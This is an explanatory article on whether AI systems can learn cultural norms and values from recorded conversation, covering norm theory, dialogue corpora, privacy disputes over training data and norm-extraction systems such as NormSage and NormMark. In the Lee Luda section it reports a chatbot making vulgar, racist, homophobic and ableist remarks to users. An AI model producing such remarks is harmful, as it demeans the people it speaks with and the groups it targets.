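# Learning cultural norms and values from recorded human dialogue: what it would take for an AI system to internalise them

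## What norms and values are, and what internalising them means

People learn much of their culture from conversation, by noticing what others say, what they correct and what they leave uncorrected, and adjusting their own conduct. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have asked whether a machine could learn norms and values the same way, from recordings of human conversation and from its own exchanges with people. The answer depends on what counts as a norm and on how holding a norm differs from being able to recite it.

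Someone answers a ringing phone in a library reading room. A stranger says, "Could you take that outside?" and the phone's owner apologises. Anyone in the room could state a rule afterwards, although nobody has stated one.

### Norms, conventions, sanctions and values

A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. In the reading room, the norm is roughly that people do not hold phone conversations. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples ranging from rules against theft to rules about how loudly to talk, and notes that a rule can shape behaviour without anyone writing it down.

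The word "norm" also has two meanings. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called this the difference between "is" and "ought", and showed how far the two can diverge. In their first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. When the experimenters had littered the garage floor, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the floor had been swept clean. The gap widened to 54% against 6% if the visitors had just seen someone else drop a handbill. Americans widely disapproved of littering at the time, so the state of the floor changed only the evidence of what other people did. A 2021 replication, which FORRT's *Social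 Norms* summarises, again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering, though even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

If half the readers in the library took calls at their desks, the descriptive norm would be weaker, but the stranger's request would still express the injunctive one. Theorists disagree about whether such a rule would remain a norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people both follow it and demand that others follow it. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, do not require both. Their example is cheating, which is common even though few people would call it permissible, and their program records how often people do something separately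 from whether they may do it. The looser definition seems better for learning from conversation, because people complain most about what others keep doing.

A norm differs from a popular taste or a habit because people demand it of each other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz observe that many people put milk in their coffee but nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas people do expect each other to queue for the coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes a similar point with the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which does not depend on expecting others to do the same.

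A convention, by contrast, solves a coordination problem. Once others follow it, each person gains by following it too, as with a shared sign language or the place of the fork beside the plate. Leaving a coat on a library chair to show that the seat is taken is a convention in this sense. The phone rule is not, because the phone's owner would rather stay seated and talk, and would do best if everyone else kept quiet during that one call.

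A sanction is any response that penalises a breach of a norm, from a fine to a disapproving silence. "Could you take that outside?" is phrased as a polite question, but it penalises the owner with some embarrassment, and the apology shows that the owner accepts the standard behind it. Sanctions are good evidence of a norm, but a norm can exist without them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that a community might follow a norm so reliably that no one ever had to enforce it.

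The value behind the phone rule is consideration for people who are trying to concentrate. A value is something a person or group cares about, and it can justify, rank or overrule norms. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) treats norms as instructions for particular settings and values as ideals, such as loyalty or honesty, that many different actions can serve. If a reader collapses, concern for their life overrules the phone rule, and the nearest person calls an ambulance from the desk.

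### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Given "Could you take that" from a recorded text, an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Training changes every weight very slightly to make the word that did follow, "outside", a little more probable. Over a text of words w₁, w₂ and so on, training reduces the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where each term is large when the model gave the true next word a low probability.

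Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this first stage, pre-training, as learning to predict how a document continues. Developers then turn the pre-trained model into an assistant by having it write the assistant's part in a dialogue. They shape how it writes that part through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some forms of fine-tuning reward good answers instead of giving the model answers to copy.

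In pre-training, a model has to predict both the person on the phone and the person who objects, and predicting the breach lowers its error just as much as predicting the rebuke. Anthropic writes in its research on the "assistant axis" that models at this stage learn to simulate heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers, and that later training puts one character at the centre. A model can therefore know a great deal about a norm before anything has determined whether the norm will guide its own conduct.

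Text in the current conversation can also change what a model does. If a user describes the reading-room exchange and then asks what to do about a ringing phone, the model will probably draw on it. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so nothing carries over to a new conversation unless other software copies the text across. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping how models behave, says that prompting of this kind "gets shockingly far, but not stable", whereas training puts traits into the weights, where they affect every conversation.

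Weights store habits and verbal tics as well as norms, so a norm's presence in the weights doesn't show that the system has internalised it. Many norms are also too local to fix in advance. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI agents need to read the norms of a setting as they act, and that no stock of rules loaded beforehand can replace this ability. More likely, training would supply a lasting tendency to look for the standards in force and respect them, and the context would supply many of those standards.

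### Four marks of internalising

The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people internalise norms in childhood, so that the norms become part of their motives and breaking them brings guilt or shame even when nobody would punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition gives a test for this. If rewards, punishments and other people's expectations are removed, someone who complied only because of them will stop, while someone with an intrinsic motive will still be motivated to follow the norm. A person can override that motive, as when a diner feels that a 20% tip is due but leaves without paying it.

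Guilt is a poor criterion for whether a language model has internalised a norm, because there is no agreed way to detect guilt in a model. Conduct is easier to examine. Internalising a norm can be defined, for both people and machines, as acquiring it so that it guides conduct in new cases, without a prompt or an observer, and in a way that responds to reasons and to change.

Internalising a norm partly means applying it in new situations. A system that has learned the reading-room rule should see that it also covers a voice message played aloud, a video call on a laptop and a loud game, and that a very similar rule holds in an examination hall. It should also see that the rule does not apply in the library café. Norms are so local that a learner that applied every rule everywhere would usually be wrong. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday settings, including a library,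 a beach and a boardroom, and asked them to list what one should do there, or what one may not do. For each of eight settings, the researchers took the ten most frequent answers of each kind. Of the resulting 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

The system must also separate the norm from incidental habits. Any recording of the exchange includes details that have no bearing on the rule, such as the stranger's accent, the words "could you", the ringtone, and the fact that a stranger spoke rather than a librarian. Every reader in the room might also happen to be wearing headphones. A system that concluded that people must wear headphones in libraries, or that only strangers may object to noise, would have mistaken incidental details for the norm.

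Another mark of internalisation is that the system acts consistently with what it says, even when nobody has raised the subject and nobody is checking. A language model can easily say that people shouldn't take calls in a reading room. A harder case is an assistant that manages someone's phone and can tell from a calendar entry that its user is in the library. It meets this mark if it silences the ringer without anyone mentioning noise, and does so whether or not it has reason to think that developers are testing it. A fair test would remove the chance of a rebuke but keep other readers in the room, because the rule loses most of its point when the noise would disturb nobody.

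People only partly meet this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, studies often find no correlation between people's beliefs about honesty, which children learn early, and their behaviour. The entry also reports that people often follow norms even when completely anonymous, and that their beliefs about what others think they should do often predict their behaviour better than their personal convictions. Perfect consistency would therefore exceed the human standard, so an AI system's lapses should be compared with a human baseline.

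Finally, the system responds to reasons, exceptions and changes in the norm. If the caller is a hospital with urgent news, the owner may answer at once and whisper on the way to the door. If the library turns the reading room into a space for group work, the rule lapses, and a system that still shushed people would be following it after its purpose had gone. Such changes are common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviours, including using a mobile phone, in 10 situations, including being in a library. In 26 of the societies, comparison with a survey from twenty years earlier showed that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A model with fixed weights would miss the next such shift unless it could learn of it from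 its surroundings.

Someone can respond to reasons without giving way to pressure. A caller who says that everyone takes calls here now is making a claim about the descriptive norm. The claim may be false, and even if true, it would not settle what the other readers accept. The Knight Institute essay cites Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", a fair-minded observer whom people imagine judging their conduct. Smith's moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even when no one would blame them. All four marks concern outward behaviour, so they also do not establish whether good moral performance rests on moral competence.

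### From robot manners to enforced classifications

The idea of machines that learn norms took shape in robotics before language models could hold a conversation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a project on this at Brown and Tufts universities, led by Malle. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) gives the example of a phone ringing in a quiet library. A person would hurry to silence it, whisper, and go outside to talk, while an automatic answering system of the time would do none of these things. Reza Ghanadan, who managed the programme, said that there are enormously many norms, that each context activates only some of them, and that they conflict and keep changing.

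Malle and colleagues later wrote a norm as a list of five parts, N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is how strongly people demand or forbid the action, on a scale that can range from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest requirement. P is the extent to which people comply. For the phone rule, S is the library's users, C the reading room, A talking on the phone, and D_f some way below zero. One exchange reveals little of this. The stranger's remark identifies the action and suggests the context, and its mild wording hints at D_f. It reveals almost nothing about P, since the stranger could have said the same thing whether such calls were rare or common.

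Malle, Bello and Scheutz doubted that a robot could learn all the norms it needs just by watching people. Obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action, and people seldom praise each other for doing only what a norm requires. They proposed giving a robot a starting set of norms and letting it improve them through instruction, observation, approval and disapproval. In Malle and colleagues' version of the plan, researchers collect the norms of a particular workplace, people correct a program's proposed actions in a game, and the work then moves to virtual reality before any robot meets the public. Language models start differently, because pre-training already gives them a vast, unsorted record of people talking about how to behave.

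A second line of thought came from the study of law. In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast asked how a community could keep order without police or courts. In their account, people base their behaviour on a shared classification of acts as wrongful or not, and ordinary members uphold it by penalising wrongful acts. The penalties include boycotts and simple disapproval.

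Their model shows why the classification has to be shared. A seller deals with two buyers at a price P and can save the cost c by cheating one of them. Each buyer can respond by refusing to buy in the next period, whose profits the seller discounts by a factor δ. Losing one sale costs the seller δ(P − c), and losing two costs twice that. With P = 10, c = 6 and δ = 0.9, cheating saves 6, one boycott costs 3.6 and two cost 7.2. Only a joint boycott deters the seller, so the buyers must agree on what counts as cheating. The stranger in the library is in a similar position. One person's annoyance is easy to ignore, but the phone's owner takes the request seriously because the rest of the room is likely to support it.

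The Knight Institute essay applies this theory to AI. It defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust future actions. Researchers have since begun to test this ability in experiments. Normative competence alone falls short of internalising norms, because an agent that only predicted penalties would take the call whenever it expected no complaint, however many people it disturbed. The essay therefore also requires compliance, meaning principled adherence to the community's rules as they change.

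The theory also gives a reason to look for norms in recorded talk. The essay counts mocking and criticism as punishment, and in small foraging societies without formal leaders, people classify behaviour and punish it through the same group discussions. When a group's classifications exist only in conduct and belief, the essay calls the resulting order "culture". An outsider can learn it by watching what people do and avoid, asking them, and listening when they object.

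## Choosing which conversations to record

An outsider who hopes to learn a group's norms by listening needs to hear somebody break a norm, or come close to it, and somebody else react. The outsider also has to know enough about the setting to tell what the reaction was about. Few recordings offer all of this, and researchers built most existing collections (corpora) for other purposes.

### Four kinds of recording

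Everyday talk between people is the obvious place to start. *The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest collections, with 1,656 video calls recorded in 2020 between pairs of strangers in the United States. The calls total more than 850 hours and 7 million words of English. The researchers recruited people aged 19 to 66 through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and paired them by availability. They told each pair to talk about whatever they liked, as if they had just met at a social event. After the call, both speakers answered questions about the conversation and each other. For someone studying norms, those answers may be as useful as the talk itself, since a person can hide irritation during a call and admit to it afterwards.

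Strangers on a first call are probably on their best behaviour, though. Neither is the other's boss or parent, and they never have to speak again after the half-hour, so they have little reason to correct each other. Collections of recordings between people who know each other are much smaller. The Freiburg Multimodal Interaction Corpus (FreMIC) has 38 conversations in English, about 30 hours in total, mostly among students at one German university and their friends and relatives.

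Television dramas contain the kinds of quarrels that strangers avoid. In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) used CPED, a set of transcripts from 40 Chinese television shows with 11,832 conversations and 132,723 turns. They added 4,141 conversations from the scripts of Chinese series, in which every turn is labelled with the relationship between speaker and listener. Scriptwriters need conflict, so their characters presumably break norms, and are rebuked for it, more often than people do in real life. Scripts may therefore be a fair guide to how strongly people demand or forbid an action (D_f in Malle and colleagues' notation for norms) but a poor guide to how far people comply (P).

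Online threads also contain open criticism, and they need no transcribing. Pujari and Goldwasser's third source, from a DARPA programme on cultural understanding, has 6,763 conversations from Chinese forums and chats, with labels marking norm violations. Another Mandarin corpus, LDC2022E20 from the Linguistic Data Consortium, mixes text with audio and video. In *NORMMARK*, Moghimifar, Qu and colleagues (2023) used 13,074 segments of its dialogue, about eight sentences each, and transcribed the spoken ones with the speech-recognition program Whisper. Each segment has one of eight labels: apology, criticism, greeting, request, persuasion, thanks, taking leave, or none. A "criticism" label shows that someone objected but not which standard they had in mind, so turning such passages into rules takes further work.

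Logs of people talking to AI systems are the cheapest to collect, because the conversation is text from the start and the software saves all of it, with the time of each message. WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT in dozens of languages. The Allen Institute for AI collected them by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. AI companies hold far larger logs of their own.

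### How talk with AI differs from talk between people

Logs of people talking to an AI are a poor sample of how people treat each other. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) compared 15,881 English conversations from WildChat with 10,784 from Topical-Chat, in which two people discuss general subjects. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 on five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The sentence "You have to give respect to get respect" scored 0.97 on authority. A second program counted 32 markers of politeness, such as hedges, thanks and apologies. Because the two corpora differ in many ways, Mitiaeva and Xiao compared the two parties within each conversation, then checked whether the gap between them was larger when one was an AI.

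The difference in moral language was much larger between ChatGPT and its users than between two people. ChatGPT used more of it than its users on all five themes, most of all on loyalty and authority, with effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.45 (0 means no difference). Between two people, no theme had an effect size above 0.10. Moral language also built up gradually in the middle of human conversations, whereas ChatGPT's started high and stayed level whatever the user wrote. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that the AI's moral tone is set in advance, while people work theirs out together.

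The results on politeness are more mixed. ChatGPT used far more emotional language than its users, most of it warm, with an effect size of 0.47. Users softened their messages more, with hedges, apologies and "please". Mitiaeva and Xiao emphasise this difference, but its effect size was only 0.04. They also measured how closely each message matched the one before it in vocabulary, grammar, courtesy and mood. Closer matching tended to follow when a person softened a message (regression coefficient +0.30), but less close matching tended to follow when ChatGPT did (−0.47). In both corpora, leaving the other party room to steer the conversation was associated with closer matching.

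Some of this difference may come from the corpora and not from the AI. The speakers in Topical-Chat were equals who had been reading the same sort of articles, while WildChat users mostly came to get something done. The AI messages all came from older OpenAI models, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and moral language was already declining from one generation to the next. Still, the gap in moral language is wide enough that a learner should not treat the assistant's half of a log as evidence of human manners, because training on it would mostly teach a new model the habits of an old one.

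The human half of these conversations is also distorted. Earlier studies that Mitiaeva and Xiao review found that people become less polite to AI over a conversation, and do so faster than with other people. Older chat systems also tended to respond to abuse by changing the subject or replying with bland courtesy. A system learning from such logs could easily treat the abuse as acceptable, because no sanction follows it.

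The same gap appears in a well-known exchange from 2023, when the journalist Kevin Roose spent an evening questioning Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) examined the transcript using politeness theory, which holds that a question calls for an answer or an excuse. When the chatbot refused to reveal its code name, it apologised and gave a reason. When it asked Roose about himself, he repeatedly changed the subject without apologising or giving a reason. Some commentators later criticised him for this in the press, but a model trained on the transcript would not see their criticism. Logs like these are better evidence of how people want an AI to treat them, which a system can learn from users' replies.

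### What a transcript leaves out

In a transcript, "Could you take that outside?" might be a request, a reproach, or a joke between friends who are both on the phone. Someone in the library would know which from the speaker's voice and face. *Specific facial signals associate with categories of social actions conveyed through questions* reports a study of 34 pairs of Dutch acquaintances who talked for an hour each. The study linked facial signals to what speakers use questions to do, and a transcript records none of those signals.

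Careful transcribers can preserve part of what the voice conveys. *The effect of gesture expressivity on emotional resonance in storytelling interaction* describes how the FreMIC transcripts mark overlaps, pauses, changes of speed, loudness, pitch, stretched and broken-off words, voice quality and laughter. Such detailed transcription is practical for 30 hours of talk, but the larger corpora rely on software that mostly captures just the words. Moghimifar and colleagues, whose program reads only text, expect that sound and images would help it recognise norms.

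Pauses are especially easy to misread. Marginal Revolution's *How to talk on Zoom* (2023) quotes a passage reporting that people took an average of 297 milliseconds to answer a yes/no question face to face and 976 milliseconds on Zoom. The researchers suspected that a small audio delay disrupts how speakers synchronise. Nearly a second of silence before "yes" is average on Zoom, but face to face it can sound like reluctance, which can be a mild sanction. A system that learned the meaning of pauses from CANDOR's video calls would therefore probably miss some disapproval in face-to-face conversation.

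Transcripts also seldom record the speakers' relationship, although many norms depend on it, such as who may interrupt, tease, or give an order. Pujari and Goldwasser trained a language model to add relationship labels to two of their three sources, which had none. This is sensible, but it risks circularity. If the model labels a speaker as the junior employee because she sounds deferential, the data will show junior employees being deferential whether or not they are.

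### What even a full recording lacks

Even perfect sound and video would not reveal norms that nobody breaks or mentions. Suppose that 1,000 hours of recordings from a library reading room contain no whistling. The library's users might forbid it, or they might never feel like whistling. More hours without whistling would do little to show which explanation is right, while a recording of one person whistling and a few others turning to look would help much more.

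Sanctions often leave no trace either. People punish each other by not replying, by not inviting someone again, or by taking their business elsewhere, and a recording of the next dinner doesn't include the person who wasn't invited. In CANDOR, slightly more than 3,000 participants reported at least one occasion when their partner failed to turn up, and Reece and colleagues paid people $1.50 when this happened. But they discarded every session with only one person in it, so the corpus contains none of these breaches of a norm and no record of how the people left waiting felt about them.

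Whether a remark is acceptable also depends on what the speakers already know. Pujari and Goldwasser give the example of a joke about an older relative's bad memory, which may be fine in one family but cruel in another where the relative has dementia. The words and even the laughter could be the same in both. Speakers interpret remarks using what the psychologist Herbert Clark called common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they assume they share, much of which dates from before the recording began.

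Children learn norms from much less language than a model does, probably in part because they know the background to what people say. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. All of CANDOR contains about as many words as a child hears in a year. A model's training text therefore includes far more rebukes than any child hears, but nearly all of them were meant for somebody else. A child is in the room, knows the people, sees who goes quiet, and has often just done the thing that caused the reaction. Adding more transcripts only partly makes up for the lack of this background.

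### Whose norms the speakers have

The choice of speakers limits which norms a system can learn, and sometimes determines which of two opposite norms it learns. Pujari and Goldwasser give the example of calling the boss by their first name, which is common in Western workplaces and rare in Asian ones. A system that learned from Chinese office dramas would treat "Morning, David" as a breach when a junior clerk says it to the head of the department. One that learned from American offices would treat it as normal, and might interpret "Good morning, Director Miller" as stiff or sarcastic.

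A learner trained on both sets of recordings has to store the community along with the rule, as Malle and colleagues' notation does with S. If it ignored where each conversation took place, it would conclude that first names are acceptable about half the time, which is wrong in both places. It would learn very little about this norm, in either form, from CANDOR, despite that corpus's size, because nobody in it is talking to their boss.

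Differences within a country matter too. The people in FreMIC had an average age of 26, and those in the Dutch study 23, so both corpora better represent the manners of young adults around universities than those of Germany or the Netherlands as a whole. Moghimifar and colleagues warn that their program, developed on Mandarin conversations, may not work for other cultures without further tuning.

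Asking permission narrows the range again. About 15,000 people completed CANDOR's first survey, but only about 3,500 had a conversation that the researchers could process. Human reviewers then removed some 300 of roughly 2,000 calls, either for technical faults or because someone who had not agreed to be filmed came into view, for instance when a participant wanted the other speaker to say hello to one of their children. Reece and colleagues were right to delete those calls, but doing so removed some of the few moments of family life in the corpus.

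### Lee Luda and the private messages

Private conversations, in which friends, couples and families tell each other off, would teach the most about norms, but they are also the ones people least expect a company to read. Keeping a confidence is itself a norm, so a developer who collects private conversations without asking breaks one of the rules the system is supposed to learn.

The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' messages on a very large scale from KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging service. It used the messages to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which attracted more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. In January 2021 people complained that Lee Luda was making vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the national privacy regulator, the Personal Information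 Protection Commission, opened an investigation.

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the regulator's findings on Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Lee Luda. Scatter Lab had trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users and had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, telephone numbers and addresses. Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a real woman had written to a friend or partner. The company had also posted models publicly on GitHub, together with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

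Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because the terms they accepted when they logged in included a clause about "New Service Development". The regulator decided that nobody could have foreseen from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot, so the clause did not amount to explicit consent. In April 2021 it found eight violations of the privacy law and fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Even a clearer clause would have covered only the person who installed the app, not the friend or partner they were messaging.

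The fine came to about 172 won (15 US cents) per user, which would hardly deter a company that needed the data. In a later civil case, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of users on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected two further defences: that the company had disguised the data well enough, and that training a chatbot was scientific research and so needed no consent. It awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 users could claim even the smallest award, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, more than 500 times the fine.

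The CANDOR researchers, by contrast, told people in the consent form that they would record sound and video, might make the recordings public, and could not rule out that someone would identify the participants. Because participants would be meeting a stranger, the researchers asked them to confirm their agreement again. Each person earned $15 for the task. The FreMIC researchers went further and let speakers choose which of their data others could use, and for what. Getting consent on these terms is slow and expensive, which is a large part of why carefully collected corpora are small.

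### Paid calls, wearable recorders and the law

In 2025 the phone app Neon offered users up to $30 a day to record their calls, and sold the recordings to AI companies. It reached second place among social apps in Apple's US store that September, but went offline within days, after TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless both people had the app. Recording one side gives the other person at least some privacy, but it isn't much use for learning norms, because it usually leaves out the reaction to what the user said.

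Consent is a problem for chat logs even though only one of the parties is a person, because users write about their partners, patients and colleagues, who have not agreed to be recorded. People may also read the logs. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to help improve OpenAI's models.

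In 2026, recording spread to ordinary conversation. By July, some people in technology circles were recording all their conversations, including private ones (Tangermann, 2026, *People Are Starting to Record Every Conversation They Have Without Disclosing It*). In September, Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) described privacy fears that could slow sales of such devices. Apple then added two listening features to its watch, Siri Recap and Live Rewind, which reached developers in November (Six Colors, 2026, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*). When Cox tried them out for *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), the watch captured conversations he was not part of, including some in a café among people who had not consented. State attorneys general began looking into the features soon afterwards (Cox, 2026, *State Attorneys General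 Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*).

The law on recording conversations with wearable devices is unsettled. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, while California and around ten other states require everyone's agreement for a private conversation. The person wearing the device is responsible for complying, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026). The one-participant rule is little help when a watch picks up a conversation at the next table in a café, because nobody at that table has agreed. Whether the recording is legal may then depend on whether people in a café can reasonably expect privacy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have penalised people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered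 private (LAist, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026). Clegg's *Smart wearables challenge UK privacy laws through invisible surveillance* (2026) argues that smart glasses are testing the limits of UK privacy law in schools and workplaces.

Permission to record people's conversations also doesn't cover training a model on them. Scatter Lab's users gave it their messages willingly, but for another purpose, and the company still lost the case. A developer who wanted to train on a watch's recordings of daily life would face the same objection from the wearer, and a stronger one from everyone else it recorded.

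## Extracting norms from transcripts as written rules

The most direct way to extract norms from recordings that developers are allowed to use is to have a language model read each conversation and write down the rules that apply in it. The result is a list in ordinary language, which people can read and dispute before any system acts on it.

DARPA funded much of this work through its programme on cultural understanding. The test plan from NIST (2023), the US standards agency, used "norm discovery" for both detecting known norms and discovering new ones. A system can detect known norms by matching a conversation against a list, but it has to learn from the conversation to discover new ones.

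### How NormSage writes a rule

Fung, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023), in *NORMSAGE*, built a system of this kind around GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They ran it on English and Chinese conversations, including text messages and scenes from television comedies about people of different cultures.

GPT-3 first takes the dialogue and any background, such as a plot summary, and lists each speaker's culture where the text reveals it. For *Outsourced*, a comedy about an American salesman who must train his replacement in India, the list contains "Todd Anderson: American" and "Puro: Indian". GPT-3 is then prompted with the conversation and these labels to generate candidate rules for the norms behind what people say.

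A well-formed rule must make sense on its own and contain both a behaviour and a judgement about whether that behaviour is acceptable or how often it occurs. "Deliver the best results" fails because it contains no judgement. Rules in this format are easy to read, but a list of them can mix injunctive and descriptive norms without marking which is which.

GPT-3 then checks the candidate rules it has produced, using two prompts. The first is for judging whether a rule is correct. The second is for judging whether the conversation supports the rule, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, and explaining why. The second check also shows who keeps a norm and who breaks it. In one scene, a Mr Khan, furious about a lost booking, shouts over the property manager, and GPT-3 classifies this as breaking the rule that people should listen to others and let them speak.

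NormSage produced more than 20,500 different norms, at about nine seconds per dialogue. Paid raters scored them from 1 to 5. Norms from Chinese conversations averaged 4.6 for correctness, 4.3 for relevance to the conversation and 3.8 for insight, and norms from English ones scored about the same for correctness. Fung and colleagues also took pairs of contradictory norms from two cultures, hid the names of the cultures, and asked people familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. They got 80% right, where guessing would give 50%. That is encouraging, though people would match a stereotype to its culture as easily as a real norm.

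The best-known figure from the paper is an AUC of 94.6% for matching norms to conversations. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a system ranks things. Suppose the system scores how strongly a norm bears on a conversation. Take one pairing at random where the norm does bear on it, with score s₊, and one where it does not, with score s₋. Then

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋).

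With an AUC of 94.6%, NormSage would rank an irrelevant norm above a relevant one in about one pair in 18, compared with one in two by chance. AUC is usually higher than accuracy because it doesn't depend on a cutoff between "relevant" and "irrelevant". NormSage judged relevance correctly 79% of the time. When it also had to say whether the speaker kept or broke the norm, it was right 80% of the time if the prompt named the speaker and 68% if it did not. Naming the speaker helps because one person often breaks a norm while another objects. The test set had only 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little.

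The correctness check is weaker. GPT-3 reached an AUC of 85.3% on 100 norms, half of them wrong, while a different model, T0pp, reached 92%. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 was biased towards accepting these norms because it had generated them.

### The reading-room exchange in the pipeline

The library exchange is a useful test because it is so short. The transcript might contain a ringtone, "Hello, yes, I can talk", then "Could you take that outside?" and "Sorry". Nobody's nationality comes up, so the list of cultures stays empty. If the transcript says where the people are, a model could propose any of these rules:

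- It is not acceptable to hold a phone conversation in a library reading room.
- It is rude to talk on the phone in public.
- It is not acceptable to answer a phone in a reading room when a stranger is sitting nearby.

The first rule is good but slightly cautious, since it doesn't mention voice messages or loud games. The second is too broad because it would forbid a call in the library café or on the street. The third is too narrow, since it would allow the call if everyone nearby were the caller's friend.

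All three are well formed, and the phone's owner breaks all three, so a check against the conversation would pass them all. The correctness check might catch the third rule, but plenty of people would agree with the second. Fung and colleagues asked their raters whether each norm struck a balance between vague and specific, and the norms from Chinese conversations averaged 4.8 out of 5. But the raters had to rely on their own sense of how widely a norm should apply, because a single exchange doesn't show that. A recording of someone chatting on the phone in the café while nobody minds would rule out the second rule, and a recording of a reader shushing a friend would count against the third.

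Without such recordings, a model that picks the first rule is probably relying on what it already knows about libraries.

### Labelling the turns instead

NormMark, Moghimifar and colleagues' program for Mandarin dialogue, only labels each segment, for instance as an apology or a criticism. It writes no rules, so it avoids the problem of wording them. Its main idea is that the labels come in a typical order. In the training data, for example, a request is most likely to follow another request or a criticism.

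The model treats each segment of text sᵢ as the product of two hidden causes: its norm label cᵢ, and everything else about it, such as topic and wording, zᵢ. Each cause depends on its counterpart in the previous segment:

p(sᵢ, zᵢ, cᵢ | zᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁) = p(sᵢ | cᵢ, zᵢ) p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁) p(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁).

The last factor captures the order of the labels. Training uses weak supervision, here meaning that people have labelled only some of the dialogue. The unlabelled segments still help because the model has to find hidden causes that would make their text probable.

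Moghimifar and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines precision P (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall R (the share of true labels that were found) as 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the labels. NormMark scored 44.2 out of 100, against 33.6 for GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger but received only the list of labels and no training on the task. A version of NormMark that ignored the previous segment scored 39.5, so the order of the turns carries information. When trained on only 50 labelled sequences, NormMark scored 30.7, below GPT-3. All these results come from a single run in one language, and today's language models are far stronger than GPT-3.

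The labels also don't identify the standard at stake. NormMark would probably label the library exchange "request" and then "apology". In NIST's terms, this is detection. It could still be useful as a first pass over thousands of hours of talk, to find passages where somebody objects or apologises. A rule-writing model could then analyse those passages in detail.

### Putting people in the loop

Pujari and Goldwasser returned to written rules but gave people a larger role in making them. They had a language model, GPT-3.5, explain about 23,000 Chinese conversations from a cultural point of view, which produced some 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations. Many were near-duplicates. A program sorted the norm descriptions into clusters, and graduate students from the culture picked five to ten closely related descriptions to form a "norm concept". The program then added similar descriptions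 to each concept, the students marked good and bad additions, and the process repeated with the remaining descriptions.

Each concept specifies the settings where it applies, roughly what would violate it, who should follow it, and whom a violation affects. "Respect for authority", for instance, applies to anyone in a junior position in a family, workplace or organisation. This is more precise than a NormSage sentence about who owes what to whom. The students arrived at 35 concepts, which covered 64% of the norm descriptions. More local norms seem more likely to fall in the 36% that fitted none of the concepts.

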